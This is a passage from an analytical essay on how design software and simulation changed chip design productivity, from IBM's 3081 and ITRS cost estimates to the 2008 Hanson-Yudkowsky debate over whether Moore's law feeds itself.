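Some designers tried to avoid this by building the prototype from older, larger components. That became impractical as computers grew. The older boards in IBM's second generation held at most 5,000 circuits, so a copy of the 460,000-circuit 3081 would have needed at least 92 of them. The real machine needed only two or three of the new boards. Signals in the copy would also have travelled at different speeds from those in the real machine, making it a poor test of timing.

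Simulation avoided these problems because an engineer could look at any signal in the model and correct a mistake by editing a file. Case and colleagues write that it gradually became widely accepted as dense chips made prototypes harder to build. Simulation was slower, however, because a simulator has to calculate the effect of every relevant circuit one step at a time, while a prototype runs at roughly the speed of the final machine.

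The 3081, a mainframe of the early 1980s, was the first IBM product to rely on simulation to check its logic. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that simulation found 84 percent of all the 3081's logic design problems before the hardware existed. The figure is IBM's own, but it is among the clearest early measurements of what simulation could do.

The 3081 team made this possible partly by dividing the problem. Earlier simulators followed each signal change through the circuits and tracked when it would arrive. The 3081's storage elements all changed in step with a clock, so the new simulator could ignore delays within a clock cycle and calculate only the state at the end of it. A separate program checked that signals would arrive in time. The engineers also simulated a compact description of what the machine should do, rather than every gate, and used a third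 program to prove that the gates matched the description.

By 2000, IBM's standard was to find more than 96 percent of logic problems before making hardware. The share that escaped had fallen from 16 percent on the 3081 to less than 4 percent. The number of mistakes in the first hardware may not have fallen by the same factor, because it also depends on how many the design started with. If a design in 2000 started with four times as many mistakes as the 3081, about as many would still have escaped.

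### The race between the simulated and the simulating machine

Simulating a new computer on an old one is difficult because the new machine is usually larger and faster. The simulator has more to calculate for each tick of the new machine's clock, and more ticks to simulate for each second of its operation. A simulator's speed in cycles per second, the number of clock ticks it can simulate each second, shows how far it lags behind the real machine.

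Software on a System/370 mainframe simulated one of IBM's large models at only half a clock cycle per second, so a test of a million cycles would take 23 days. IBM therefore built special computers just to simulate logic. One of these, the Engineering Verification Engine (EVE), contained a large network of simple processors, each holding a list of up to 8,192 logic instructions. The processors worked through their lists at the same time, and one pass usually represented one clock cycle. EVE ran a model of a complete multiprocessor system at 250 to 1,000 cycles per second, 500 to 2,000 times as fast as the mainframe software.

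EVE's speed in practice depended heavily on how often it had to stop and exchange data with an ordinary computer, which supplied the tests and checked the results. Engineers therefore turned the test and checking programs into logic that EVE could simulate along with the design. The delays were an example of Amdahl's law, since faster logic processors would not have shortened the time EVE spent waiting for the other computer.

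In the 1990s, IBM engineers also ran simulations on the workstations under their desks. Darringer and colleagues report that one simulation program, running on RS/6000 595 workstations, simulated a PowerPC 601 processor (1 million transistors) at 350 cycles per second and a system of eight Power3 processors (128 million transistors in total) at 10 cycles per second.

The second design had 128 times as many transistors as the first, but the program ran it only 35 times slower. It handled the larger design more efficiently, processing 1.28 billion transistor-cycles per second compared with 350 million for the first. One likely reason is that the program could pack identical parts into a single calculation, and the larger system contained eight copies of the same processor. Even so, a million-cycle test that took 48 minutes on the first design would take 28 hours on the second, and the team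 would need a workstation 35 times as fast to finish it in 48 minutes.

Simulation speed depended heavily on both the computer running the simulation and the one being simulated. *Logical Verification of the NVAX CPU Chip Design* (1992) reports that engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation used its VAX computers to simulate a new VAX processor, completing about 13 cycles for each second of computing time. In the late 1990s, IBM developed two successors to EVE, the cheaper Awan and the faster but much more expensive ET3.

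| Simulating machine | Design it simulated | Cycles per second | Time for a million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/370 mainframe | Large IBM system | 0.5 | 23 days |
| EVE | Multiprocessor system | 250 to 1,000 | 17 to 67 minutes |
| VAX computer | NVAX processor | 13 | 21 hours |
| RS/6000 workstation | PowerPC 601, 1 million transistors | 350 | 48 minutes |
| RS/6000 workstation | Eight Power3 processors, 128 million transistors | 10 | 28 hours |
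| Awan | Power4 processor | over 2,500 | under 7 minutes |
| ET3 | Various designs | 50,000 to 1 million | 1 to 20 seconds |

The last column is a million divided by each speed. The designs differ too much to rank the machines, and the Awan figure also leaves out the time Awan spent exchanging data with other computers.

Engineers could make up for the low speed of a single workstation by using many at once. IBM sent separate tests to hundreds or thousands of workstations, and Darringer and colleagues report that it could simulate a billion cycles in a weekend, even with large multiprocessor models. This is plausible, since at 10 cycles per second each, about 460 workstations would complete a billion cycles in the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. But each million-cycle test would still take more than a day.

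The Digital engineers simulated about a billion cycles of their chip. At 13 cycles per second, this would have taken a single VAX almost two and a half years, so it was practical only with many machines or long running times. A processor running at one gigahertz, the speed that designers were reaching in 2000, completes a billion cycles in one second. Designers therefore had to choose their tests carefully. IBM wrote programs that generated random sequences of instructions and steered them towards situations likely to expose mistakes, such as several processors using the same piece of memory.

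Some of the progress in checking designs came from better methods instead of faster computers. Ignoring delays within each clock cycle made simulation 10 to 100 times as fast on the same hardware. An earlier IBM improvement added a third value, "unknown", to the usual 0 and 1, which helped to identify circuits that feed their output back into their input and never settle. With n feedback connections, the old simulator could need 2ⁿ passes to establish that a circuit never settles, while the new one needed at most 2n. For ten connections, that is at most 20 passes instead of as many as 1,024.

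IBM also changed its computers to make them easier for programs to test. A factory has to test each chip it makes, but a circuit with n inputs and m independent storage elements can have 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ combinations of inputs and stored values. With 20 inputs and 30 storage elements, there are more than a thousand trillion. In the early 1970s, IBM began to require designers to link the storage elements in a chain, so that a tester could load and read them directly. Programs could then treat the remaining logic as a set of much simpler circuits without memory. This limited designers' choices and took up some space on the chip, but it allowed computers to generate the tests.

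### Whether projects finished sooner

By 2000, large computer makers needed computers to develop their most complex products, and they had given those computers more work as the machines got faster. The evidence that whole projects took less time is much weaker.

Companies said that design automation saved time. The computer maker Hitachi, in *Design Automation for Large Scale Computers* (1980), called it indispensable and listed a shorter development period among its benefits. But Hitachi was describing its own system, and, as in the earlier hypothetical project, a tool can save years compared with working by hand even if the project takes at least as long as the previous one.

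Fujitsu used an older mainframe, the M-380, to simulate its new M-780. It then announced a special simulation processor with a peak speed 3,000 times that of the M-380, and hoped to halve the time for testing new designs to six months, Tech Monitor reported. If computing had taken up the whole year, a processor running at that speed would have finished in about three hours. Fujitsu may have expected people to still need six months to write tests and correct mistakes, or it may have planned to run far more tests.

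IBM's Power4 processor is a better example of computers changing a project's schedule. Its designers wrote a simplified model of the processor that they could run a year before the detailed hardware description was ready. This let the verification team start early, and Darringer and colleagues say that writing the model led the designers to a sound detailed design faster. They don't say how long the project would have taken without the model or how long earlier processors took.

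In 1981, Case and colleagues, who had built IBM's design systems, expected that designers would need to customise the next generation of chips more heavily to make use of their density. They thought this would take much more work than assembling chips from standard parts. Their immediate problem was to stop development from taking longer, and they wrote that better techniques would be necessary to keep design times "within economical levels".

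## What design software saved as chips grew, 1980s to 2013

Chips soon outgrew anything IBM's engineers had to design in 1981. By 1995, the largest held about 20 million transistors. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes a printed plot of one quarter-millimetre square of such a chip. Plotting the whole chip, which was about 2 centimetres across, would have filled 6,400 pages.

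Nobody could draw that much by hand. For chips to keep growing without design teams growing as fast, each engineer had to produce far more working circuitry in a year. Several changes made this possible, and only some depended on faster computers.

### From drawing transistors to assembling blocks

In the 1970s, a chip designer usually worked for the company that made the chip and needed detailed knowledge of its factory. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto showed how to separate design from manufacturing. Their 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, reduced the factory's requirements to a short list of rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between wires. The rules gave each distance as a multiple of one basic length, so when factories learned to print finer patterns, designers could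 often reuse an old layout by reducing that length.

Mead and Conway also taught designers to build a chip from regular blocks, each made of smaller blocks, so that an engineer could draw one memory cell and repeat it thousands of times. Seitz compares the chip factory to a printer who uses the same paper for any photograph. Their method was mostly a new way of organising work. Faster computers would not have supplied the design rules, though designers did use computers to draw layouts and check them against those rules.

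Hardware description languages then replaced drawings of gates with code. One line of code can describe a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, which takes more than a hundred gates to build. Sawant and Giordan, in *RTL Emulation*, credit text-based design with letting engineers describe circuits of hundreds of thousands of gates by the mid-1990s. The languages were a better notation, but engineers needed fast computers to simulate their designs.

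Writing code would have saved much less time if engineers still had to translate it into gates by hand. Synthesis programs took over that job. Suppose an output should be 1 when A and B are both 1, or when A and C are both 1. Built literally, this takes three gates. A program can rewrite it so that it takes only two:

AB + AC = A(B + C)

A real synthesis program looks for savings like this across many thousands of gates, while making sure signals arrive on time. Progress depended mainly on better algorithms for finding these savings. Faster computers helped by letting the same algorithms handle larger circuits and try more alternatives.

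Reusing finished blocks, such as licensed processor cores, saved even more work, because engineers didn't have to design those parts at all. Siemens (2013) attributes the growth of reuse to demand for processor cores and standard interfaces. *Design Reuse without Verification Reuse Is Useless* (Hamid, 2012) reports that by 2012 reused blocks could make up more than 90 percent of the gates in a chip. Reuse was again mainly a change in organisation. Companies had to agree on standard connections, and suppliers had to test and document their blocks well enough for other companies to use them.

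Engineers still had to check that the blocks worked together. Hamid argued that verification was holding back productivity because engineers could not reuse tests as easily as designs. His company sold verification software, so he had an interest in saying this, but the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS) reported that microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers.

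### The design productivity gap

In the mid-1990s, many people in the industry feared that design productivity was growing too slowly. William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, presented a chart dated March 1996 that showed chip complexity growing about 60 percent a year and design productivity about 20 percent. He called this a crisis, and the difference between the two curves became known as the "design productivity gap".

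A short calculation shows why this was alarming. Let G be the number of transistors on a chip and P the number that one engineer can design in a year. The engineering work E that the chip needs, in engineer-years, is

E = G/P

At Spencer's rates, E grows by a factor of 1.6/1.2, or 1.33, each year. It doubles about every two and a half years and grows almost eighteenfold in ten. A one-year project that needed 100 engineers in 1995 would have needed nearly 1,800 in 2005.

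Later accounts give different rates. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) cites a 1997 SEMATECH warning that manufacturing capability was growing about 40 percent a year and design capability about 20 percent. At those rates, the work for each chip would grow less than fivefold in ten years. In a talk called *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, Foster, the verification specialist behind the Siemens EDA surveys, assumed that the number of transistors doubles every 18 months, the amount of logic engineers can design doubles every two years, and the amount they can verify doubles every two and a half years. He chose these rates to illustrate a point, so they are weaker evidence than Spencer's chart, which at least reflected a consensus of design experts.

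Foster concluded that the industry never felt the effects of the gap. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* draws a similar conclusion from a 2020 industry survey, in which designs had grown but team sizes stayed roughly flat. The article credits greater reuse and better tools, among other causes. But Wong and colleagues still see productivity falling behind in 2026.

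Part of this disagreement comes from what people count as designing a transistor. A memory block can contain millions of transistors, but it is mostly one small cell repeated many times. Similarly, a second copy of a processor core adds many transistors but little new design work. ITRS's 2011 edition attributes improved hardware productivity to designers filling chips with memory and multiple cores. Another chapter of ITRS's 2001 roadmap had already projected how much of a chip would be memory if productivity grew only 42 percent with each generation of process technology, a rate it described as insufficient. By its calculation, productivity would have to double with each generation for designers to remain free to choose what to put on the chip.

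The extra cores helped designers close part of the hardware gap, but they shifted some of the difficulty to programmers, who had to write software that could use several cores at once. According to the 2011 edition, demand for software was doubling every ten months, while productivity in writing software closely tied to the hardware was doubling only every five years.

Some measures of productivity exaggerate the improvement much more. A slide in Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* (2017) claims that design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985. Its chart compares the total number of transistors manufactured with the number of electronic engineers. But making another million copies of a finished chip raises that total without any new design work.

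The industry expected to use most of its productivity gains to design larger chips. In 2001, the ITRS set a target of raising the number of logic transistors per designer per year from 1.2 million to 117 million by 2016, almost a hundredfold. Over the same period, the time to design a new chip was to fall only from 12 months to 9, though the ITRS suggested that a week of design time was worth roughly 1 percent of a chip's speed, since Moore's law kept making faster chips possible.

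### How the ITRS estimated the savings

The 2001 roadmap called the cost of design "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap". It aimed to show how much higher that cost would have been without recent innovations in design. For the roadmap, the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated how many logic gates an engineer could design in a year and how much each innovation had increased that number.

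The ITRS then estimated the cost C of designing a chip roughly as

C = (w + e) × G/P

where w is an engineer's annual pay and overheads, e is the annual cost of design software for each engineer, G is the number of gates on the chip and P is the number of gates an engineer designs in a year.

The 2001 edition applied this to a chip for a handheld organiser with 3 million gates. At 91,000 gates per engineer per year, the design took 33 engineer-years. Each engineer-year cost about $460,000 in pay, overheads and software, so the chip cost about $15 million to design. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates per engineer per year, the same chip would have needed 750 engineer-years and cost about $342 million.

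Everything except P is the same in both cases, so the other terms cancel out when one cost is divided by the other:

C without innovations / C with innovations = P with innovations / P without innovations

For 2001, this ratio is 91,000/4,000, or about 23. The cost comparison is therefore the productivity estimate expressed in dollars, and is only as reliable.

The ITRS updated the comparison in its 2003, 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011 editions. Kahng, Lee and Li report the figures from the 2013 edition in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016).

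| Edition | Reference chip | Estimated design cost | Cost without the innovations | Innovations removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Handheld organiser | $15 million | $342 million | 1993 to 2001 | 23 |
| 2003 | Handheld organiser | $20 million | $630 million | 1993 to 2003 | 31 |
| 2005 | Power-efficient chip | near $20 million | about $900 million | 1993 to 2005 | 45 to 50 |
| 2007 | Portable consumer device | $15 million | about $900 million | 1993 to 2007 | 60 |
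| 2009 | Portable consumer device | $15.7 million | about $1,800 million | 1993 to 2007 | 115 |
| 2011 | Portable consumer device | $25.7 million | about $7,708 million | 1993 to 2009 | 300 |
| 2013 | Portable consumer device | $45.4 million, with software | about $1,000 million, with software | after 2000 | 22 |

### Why the estimates do not form a series

The estimated value of design innovation falls from $7.7 billion to $1 billion between the last two rows because the estimates use different starting points. The 2011 estimate assumes that none of the innovations since 1993 happened, while the 2013 estimate assumes that those made before 2000 did. The 2013 figures also include the cost of writing software for the chip.

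Multiplying the ratios would be just as misleading. The 2001 and 2013 ratios are for different chips and different kinds of cost, so they can't be combined into a gain of about 500, even though they appear to cover successive periods. The ratios from 2001 to 2011 all start in 1993, so multiplying any of them together would count the same innovations more than once.

Some comparisons also use mismatched figures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, written by an employee of the design software company Cadence, compares a cost of about $40 million in 2011 with $7.7 billion. The $40 million includes $14.1 million for software, but the $7.7 billion covers hardware alone. The matching hardware figure is $25.7 million, so the mismatch makes the saving look smaller, with a ratio of about 190 instead of 300.

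The 2009 edition's published estimate of $1.8 billion for a chip designed without the innovations doesn't fit the ITRS's own model. That edition gives productivity of 1.2 million gates per engineer per year, 300 times the 1990 rate, so a $15.7 million chip should have cost about $4.7 billion without the innovations. Leaving out only the innovations up to 2007, as the text describes, would give about $2.4 billion. The estimated cost without innovations more than quadrupled between the 2009 and 2011 editions, but under the model it should have risen by about two thirds, as the cost of the actual chip did. Much of the jump therefore comes from inconsistent calculation rather than progress in design.

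### How much of the gain came from software

The ITRS credited each productivity gain to a particular innovation, so the effect of software can be separated from other causes. The figures below come from the 2009 and 2011 editions, and the last column classifies each innovation by the main thing that changed.

| Year | Innovation | Gates per engineer per year | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
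| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | | |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own placement and routing | 5,550 | 1.4 times | Software |
| 1995 | Engineers who take a block all the way from code to layout | 9,090 | 1.6 times | Organisation |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 4.4 times | Reuse |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 1.4 times | Reuse |
| 2001 | Linked programs from synthesis to finished layout | 91,000 | 1.6 times | Software |
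| 2003 | Linked verification programs | 125,000 | 1.4 times | Software |
| 2005 | Modelling at a higher level than ordinary hardware code | 200,000 | 1.6 times | Method |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks with over a million gates | 600,000 | 3 times | Reuse |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores | 1,200,000 | 2 times | Repetition |

Reuse multiplied productivity by about 18, while the three software innovations together multiplied it by only about 3. Even the factor of 3 may overstate software's contribution. The 1993 gain came from moving automated placement and routing from the chip manufacturer to the design team, so at least part of it was organisational.

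Removing only the three software innovations from the model would raise the cost of the 2011 chip from $25.7 million to about $80 million. Also removing the higher-level modelling of 2005, if it counts as software, would raise the cost to about $130 million. Either saving would be large, but far below the $7.7 billion that the Cadence employee's article credits to design software.

These innovations also depended on one another, which makes it difficult to assign a separate percentage of the gain to each. A company could hardly combine dozens of large blocks on one chip without software to connect and check them, so some of the gain credited to reuse also belongs to software. Semiconductor Digest, writing about the 1997 roadmap, described progress in design as a collection of tools and methods that come from many directions, each making the process more efficient.

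The ITRS estimates also leave out how much hardware description languages and synthesis saved compared with drawing gates by hand. The model starts in 1990, which the ITRS treats as the beginning of design in such languages, and its scenario without innovation still includes them.

The formula also omits the speed of the engineers' computers. If faster machines made engineers more productive, P includes that effect but doesn't separate it from other causes. The hypothetical engineers of 2011 use the methods of 1990, but the model doesn't specify whether they also use the computers of 1990. The ITRS estimates are therefore poor evidence of the feedback loop's strength.

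### Would anyone have built the $7.7 billion chip?

If each engineer had designed 4,000 gates a year, the 2011 chip would have needed more than 12,000 engineer-years. No company would have spent $7.7 billion designing a chip for a portable consumer device. Companies would have made a simpler chip, filled more of it with memory, or run software on a standard processor.

The 2001 edition of the ITRS warned that without further innovation, either costs would become prohibitive or chips would have "less valuable content". The real benefit of the innovations is therefore the difference in value between the chip companies built and the best one they could have afforded without them. This benefit must be smaller than the modelled saving, since a company could always have chosen the cheaper chip.

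The saving may be much smaller. The ITRS cites a saying in consumer electronics that transistor counts grow exponentially while the usefulness of the product grows only linearly. If that is roughly true, a chip with a tenth of the transistors would have lost much less than nine tenths of its value.

The productivity estimates are also very uncertain. A Japanese industry group estimated that in 1999 an engineer could design 360,000 gates of new logic a year, or 720,000 with reuse. Gartner/Dataquest's figure for the same year was 56,000. The ITRS noted that using the Japanese figures would make the savings even larger. But that would compare a Japanese estimate for 1999 with an American one for 1990, and the Japanese group might have given a higher figure for 1990 too. The two estimates for 1999 differ by a factor of 6 to 13, so the claimed 23-fold or 300-fold gain deserves little confidence.

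The ITRS design chapter argued for more investment in its contributors' own field, which gave them a reason to present design innovation as valuable. Edition after edition, it criticized the industry for investing far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology. That motive does not make the estimates wrong.

The design software industry's revenue is a useful but inconclusive check on the estimated savings. Kahng and colleagues found that it had stayed at just over 2 percent of chip industry revenue for two decades. If the software had really saved customers billions of dollars on each chip, its makers might have charged much more. But competition can keep the price of a very useful product low, and Kahng and colleagues ask whether the industry was earning a fair share of the value it created.

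### Testing old and new versions of the software

Kahng and colleagues also measured progress directly by running old and new versions of the same programs on the same designs. They knew of no earlier long-term study of this kind. They tested four versions, released between 2010 and 2015, of a leading placement and routing program on an encryption circuit, a display controller and a processor.

The table gives the average results for a manufacturing process known as 45-nanometre, compared with the newest version, version 15.

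| Version | Total wire length | Power used by the chip | Running time | Memory used by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% longer | 9% higher | 31% longer | 40% less |
| 12 | 11% longer | 6% higher | 90% longer | 12% less |
| 14 | 10% longer | 3% higher | 3% longer | 12% less |

The newest version produced shorter wires, used less power and finished sooner. If every version ran on the same computer, as a fair comparison requires, these gains came from better algorithms, not faster hardware. But running time fell unevenly, by only about 5 percent a year overall, and version 12 took longer than version 10. In the ITRS model, design productivity grew about 31 percent a year between 1990 and 2011. The two rates measure different things, since a program can save an engineer's time without running faster, but the gap is a reason not to attribute all of the productivity growth to software.

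The software version mattered much more on the newer 28-nanometre process. Versions 10 and 12 could not produce a usable layout of the display controller, and each broke more than 5,000 of the manufacturer's design rules. Kahng and colleagues suggest that later versions did better because the software had matured and could better handle the process's awkward connections and crowded wiring. A program that works well on an old process may be useless on a new one, so software companies have to keep improving their products just so designers can use the latest factories.

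People have to write those improvements, as IBM's programmers did for each new generation of circuits. In an earlier paper, *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era*, Kahng argued that the industry would have to develop and deliver design software faster to close the design productivity gap.

The same paper also compared eight versions, released between 2009 and 2016, of a program that checks whether signals arrive on time. The recent versions ran faster and used more memory. For the same finished layout, their estimates of the margin between a signal's arrival and its deadline differed from those of older versions by up to 73 picoseconds, because the program's method of calculating delays had changed. In a one-gigahertz chip, where the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds, that is about 7 percent of the available time. Engineers who cannot trust such a calculation have to leave a larger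 margin, which makes the chip slower or larger than it needs to be. More accurate software can therefore improve a chip even if it saves no design time.

These tests used small circuits and didn't measure how many hours engineers spent on each design. The authors say the tests are by no means comprehensive. They are still better evidence of what software contributed than the ITRS estimates, because anyone with the same programs could repeat them and they don't rely on estimating what would have happened without innovation.

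### Space on the chip that designers could not use

Kahng and colleagues report another sign that design had trouble keeping up. Each new generation of process technology allowed twice as many transistors in the same area, but since 2007 the density of leading products had grown by a factor of only 1.6 per generation.

The shortfall compounds, so actual density falls to 80 percent of what the process allows after one generation, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three. At that rate, three generations of manufacturing progress would have increased density only about as much as two used to.

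The design productivity gap was about the number of engineers a chip would need, and reusing blocks did a lot to prevent that problem. But a team can finish its chip on time with reused blocks and still leave space unused, so reuse could not prevent unused space. Some of that space was probably left unused for good reasons, such as limiting heat or allowing for small variations in manufacturing, so better software would not have recovered all of it.

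According to Kahng and colleagues, the industry's 2013 roadmap projected that better design would have to make up for one full generation of scaling by 2019 in server and desktop processors, and by 2020 in those in devices such as phones.

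## The 2008 argument over whether Moore's law fed itself

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. They argued partly about Moore's law. If engineers use computers to design better computers, the steady doubling might come from a feedback loop, or it might have another cause, with faster computers adding very little. Nobody in the debate had measured how strong the loop was, but Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment that clarifies what someone would have to measure.

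### Claims that the loop was already running

By 2008, the idea of machines that design better machines was decades old. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what he said would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good's machine was hypothetical, but the biologist Richard Dawkins applied a similar idea to ordinary computers in a 1991 lecture, according to a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the main post about Moore's law. Dawkins described how computers help design the next generation of computers and called the wider process "self-feeding co-evolution". The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument about technology in general, which he called the law of accelerating returns.

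Tim Tyler, who often commented on the debate, thought the intelligence explosion had already begun. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he argues that it requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not a machine cleverer than any person, and that people and their machines together already form such a system. His main evidence is that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery.

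Tyler also doubted that progress would suddenly speed up once people were no longer involved. He expected machines to take over programming one task at a time, as they already had with finding errors and translating high-level code, so by the time people stopped reviewing the machines' work, machines would already be doing most of the programming.

Yudkowsky summed up Tyler's position as saying that chip engineers use computers now, so Moore's law is already recursive. Tyler replied that he hadn't used those words, but he accepted the role Yudkowsky had given him. He held that developments in each generation of technology speed up progress toward the next. His evidence about processors is good, but it supports only the claim that computers are necessary for designing them, not that better computers make progress faster.

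### One bond and compound interest

Yudkowsky used an analogy with saving to explain what he thought was missing. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 too. Over t years he now earns 100,500t dollars instead of 100,000t. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but the total still grows linearly.

To get compound growth, he has to keep reinvesting what the bonds pay. If y is the value of his bonds and they grow at a rate A, then

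dy/dt = Ay, so y = y₀e^(At)

where y₀ is the starting value. With $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest, reinvesting 80 percent of the interest makes the total grow by 4 percent a year, so it doubles about every 18 years. If he invested only a thousandth of his income, he would still have a feedback loop, but it would be so weak that he might not notice it for a very long time.

Yudkowsky tells these cases apart by imagining that a man finds $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds a year regardless, he will earn no more in the long run. If he invests half of any money he finds, he will earn more every year afterwards. The effect on his income shows how strongly his wealth feeds back into it.

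A test like this is needed because the steady doubling in Moore's law has more than one possible cause. A strong feedback loop could produce it, in the same way that compound interest makes money double steadily. But Yudkowsky suggested that buyers might instead care about proportional improvements in computing power, so chip makers would spend whatever they needed to deliver the next doubling, and no more. Chips would then improve exponentially even if the engineers' own computers hardly mattered.

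### Intel's engineers with computers from 1998 or 2018

For Moore's law, the equivalent of the windfall is a change in the engineers' computers. Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers in 2008 had only 1998-era computers to work with. He then imagined giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they could run programs but not learn how the machines were made. In each case, he asked how much Moore's law would slow down or speed up.

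Yudkowsky assumed a doubling time of 18 months. Ten years would include between six and seven doublings, so the engineers' computers would be about 100 times slower or faster.

He thought two extreme answers were badly wrong. One was that the 2018 computers would cut the doubling time from 18 months to 1.8. The other was that with 1998 computers, Intel would add only as many transistors per month as it had in 1998. Chips in 2008 had about 100 times as many transistors, so at that pace the next doubling would take more than a century.

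Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change little, to perhaps 17 months with the faster computers and 19 with the slower ones. He did not think computing power was what limited Intel's research, and he guessed that Intel spent much less on computing than on salaries and factories. He added that he didn't work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him.

The two halves of this guess need different assumptions. If each doubling is a single project and computers 100 times faster save one month out of 18, the earlier formula for development time implies that computation originally took about one month. On computers 100 times slower, the same computation would take 100 months, and the project would take 117. To finish in 19, the engineers would have to cut the computation time to two months by using about 50 times as many computers or doing about a fiftieth of the work.

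When a commenter objected that nobody could simulate the newest research chips on 1998 hardware, Yudkowsky answered that Intel would buy more of the old machines and run them in clusters, still at a tiny fraction of its income. Neither gave figures. The following year, Intel's engineers reported running more than 100,000 simulation jobs per chip each week, so 50 times as many machines would probably have been a serious expense. Yudkowsky's guess about faster computers is therefore easier to defend than his guess about slower ones.

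Tyler had a different objection. He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel, but argued that they also helped people elsewhere who wrote design software, made other components and put useful information on the internet, all of which Intel's engineers used. Changing only the computers at Intel would therefore leave out most of the loop.

This is a good criticism of the test. Chip makers buy much of their design software and factory equipment from other companies, which also use computers to develop it. A better version of the experiment would change the computers of all these companies at once, and the effect would probably be larger than in Yudkowsky's version. But Tyler didn't estimate how much larger, and the effect could still be small.

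### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky illustrated a strong loop by imagining a world in which Intel's researchers are software running on the chips they design. Everyone else, including customers and investors, runs on the same chips. Each time the chips get faster, the researchers think faster.

In the real world, Moore's law for the speed of computers s at time t can be written as

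s = e^t

Here one unit of time is about 26 months, which gives a doubling every 18 months. The historical record can't be used to tell whether progress depends on calendar time or on the amount of research, because human researchers think at a roughly constant speed, so the two grow together. Yudkowsky thought it more sensible to assume that it depends on research. On that assumption, s = e^y, where y is the total time that researchers have experienced while working. For human researchers, y = t.

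Researchers running on chips experience s units of time for each unit that passes outside, so

dy/dt = s = e^y

To solve this, collect the terms in y on one side and integrate:

e^(−y) dy = dt

e^(−y) = C − t

y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. The speed of the computers is e^y, which equals 1/(C − t). It becomes infinite at time C, after a finite wait.

Each doubling takes the researchers 18 months of their own time, but to an outside observer, each takes less time than the one before.

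| Doubling | Researchers' time (months) | Calendar time (months) | Total calendar time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 2.25 | 33.75 |

The calendar times never add up to more than 36 months, however many doublings there are. The equation reaches infinity sooner, after about 26 months, because it assumes that researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for the next full doubling.

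These researchers would easily pass the windfall test. As Yudkowsky put it, "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." Given chips six doublings ahead of their own, the researchers would think 64 times as fast, and their progress, seen from outside, would speed up by the same factor.

Yudkowsky added many caveats and said the scenario was not remotely realistic. Known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time, so the equation must fail at some point. Progress might also stall for reasons that have nothing to do with the speed of thought. He gave the example of a ten-year gap in Moore's law after 2020. Researchers running 64 times as fast as people would get through ten years of work in about eight weeks, but they would still have to solve the problem that caused the gap. He also pointed out that the scenario only makes researchers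 faster, and he thought making them smarter would matter more.

The scenario also requires factories and laboratories to speed up along with the researchers. Yudkowsky assumed that they would, with robots and sensors improving at the same rate as chips, and said that if they didn't, their slower progress would limit the overall pace. The runaway depends on this assumption, because if each doubling still took three months of manufacturing and testing, the time between doublings could never fall below three months. Progress would be much faster than today's, but it would settle into steady exponential growth.

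The derivation also assumes that computers have not already been speeding up human research. Suppose instead that the speed of research has always been proportional to the speed of computers. The steady doubling in the historical record would then already include the full effect of the loop, and each unit of research would add only a constant amount of speed, so that s = 1 + y. Putting the researchers on chips would give

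dy/dt = 1 + y

which produces the same exponential growth as before, with no runaway. So the more computers have helped in the past, the less dramatic Yudkowsky's scenario becomes. This supports Tyler's view that a loop can already be running at full strength without anyone seeing an explosion.

### An answer from a former Intel employee

Jed Harris took up Yudkowsky's invitation in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He had worked at Intel and spent two years there running an AI laboratory in the division that developed manufacturing processes. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong and that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power.

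Harris pointed out that a chip's speed is limited by its critical paths, the chains of circuits where signals take longest to arrive. Engineers find these paths by simulating the chip's physics. A better simulation lets them leave less safety margin, and its quality usually depends on how much computing power they have. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, had suggested that a company could get a faster chip by shrinking an old design. Harris replied that the physics changes as circuits shrink, so the critical paths move in ways that are hard to predict without a simulation.

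Harris's other example was a colleague who worked out how to watch a chip operate under an electron microscope, using the fact that the chip's electric charges affect the microscope's beam. The colleague had to write a lot of software to control the microscope and the chip together, but it let him find the cause of some serious manufacturing problems that nobody else had been able to diagnose. Harris thought progress often depended on how quickly people could build and try tools like this. Faster computers helped because they let engineers use less efficient software that was easier to change.

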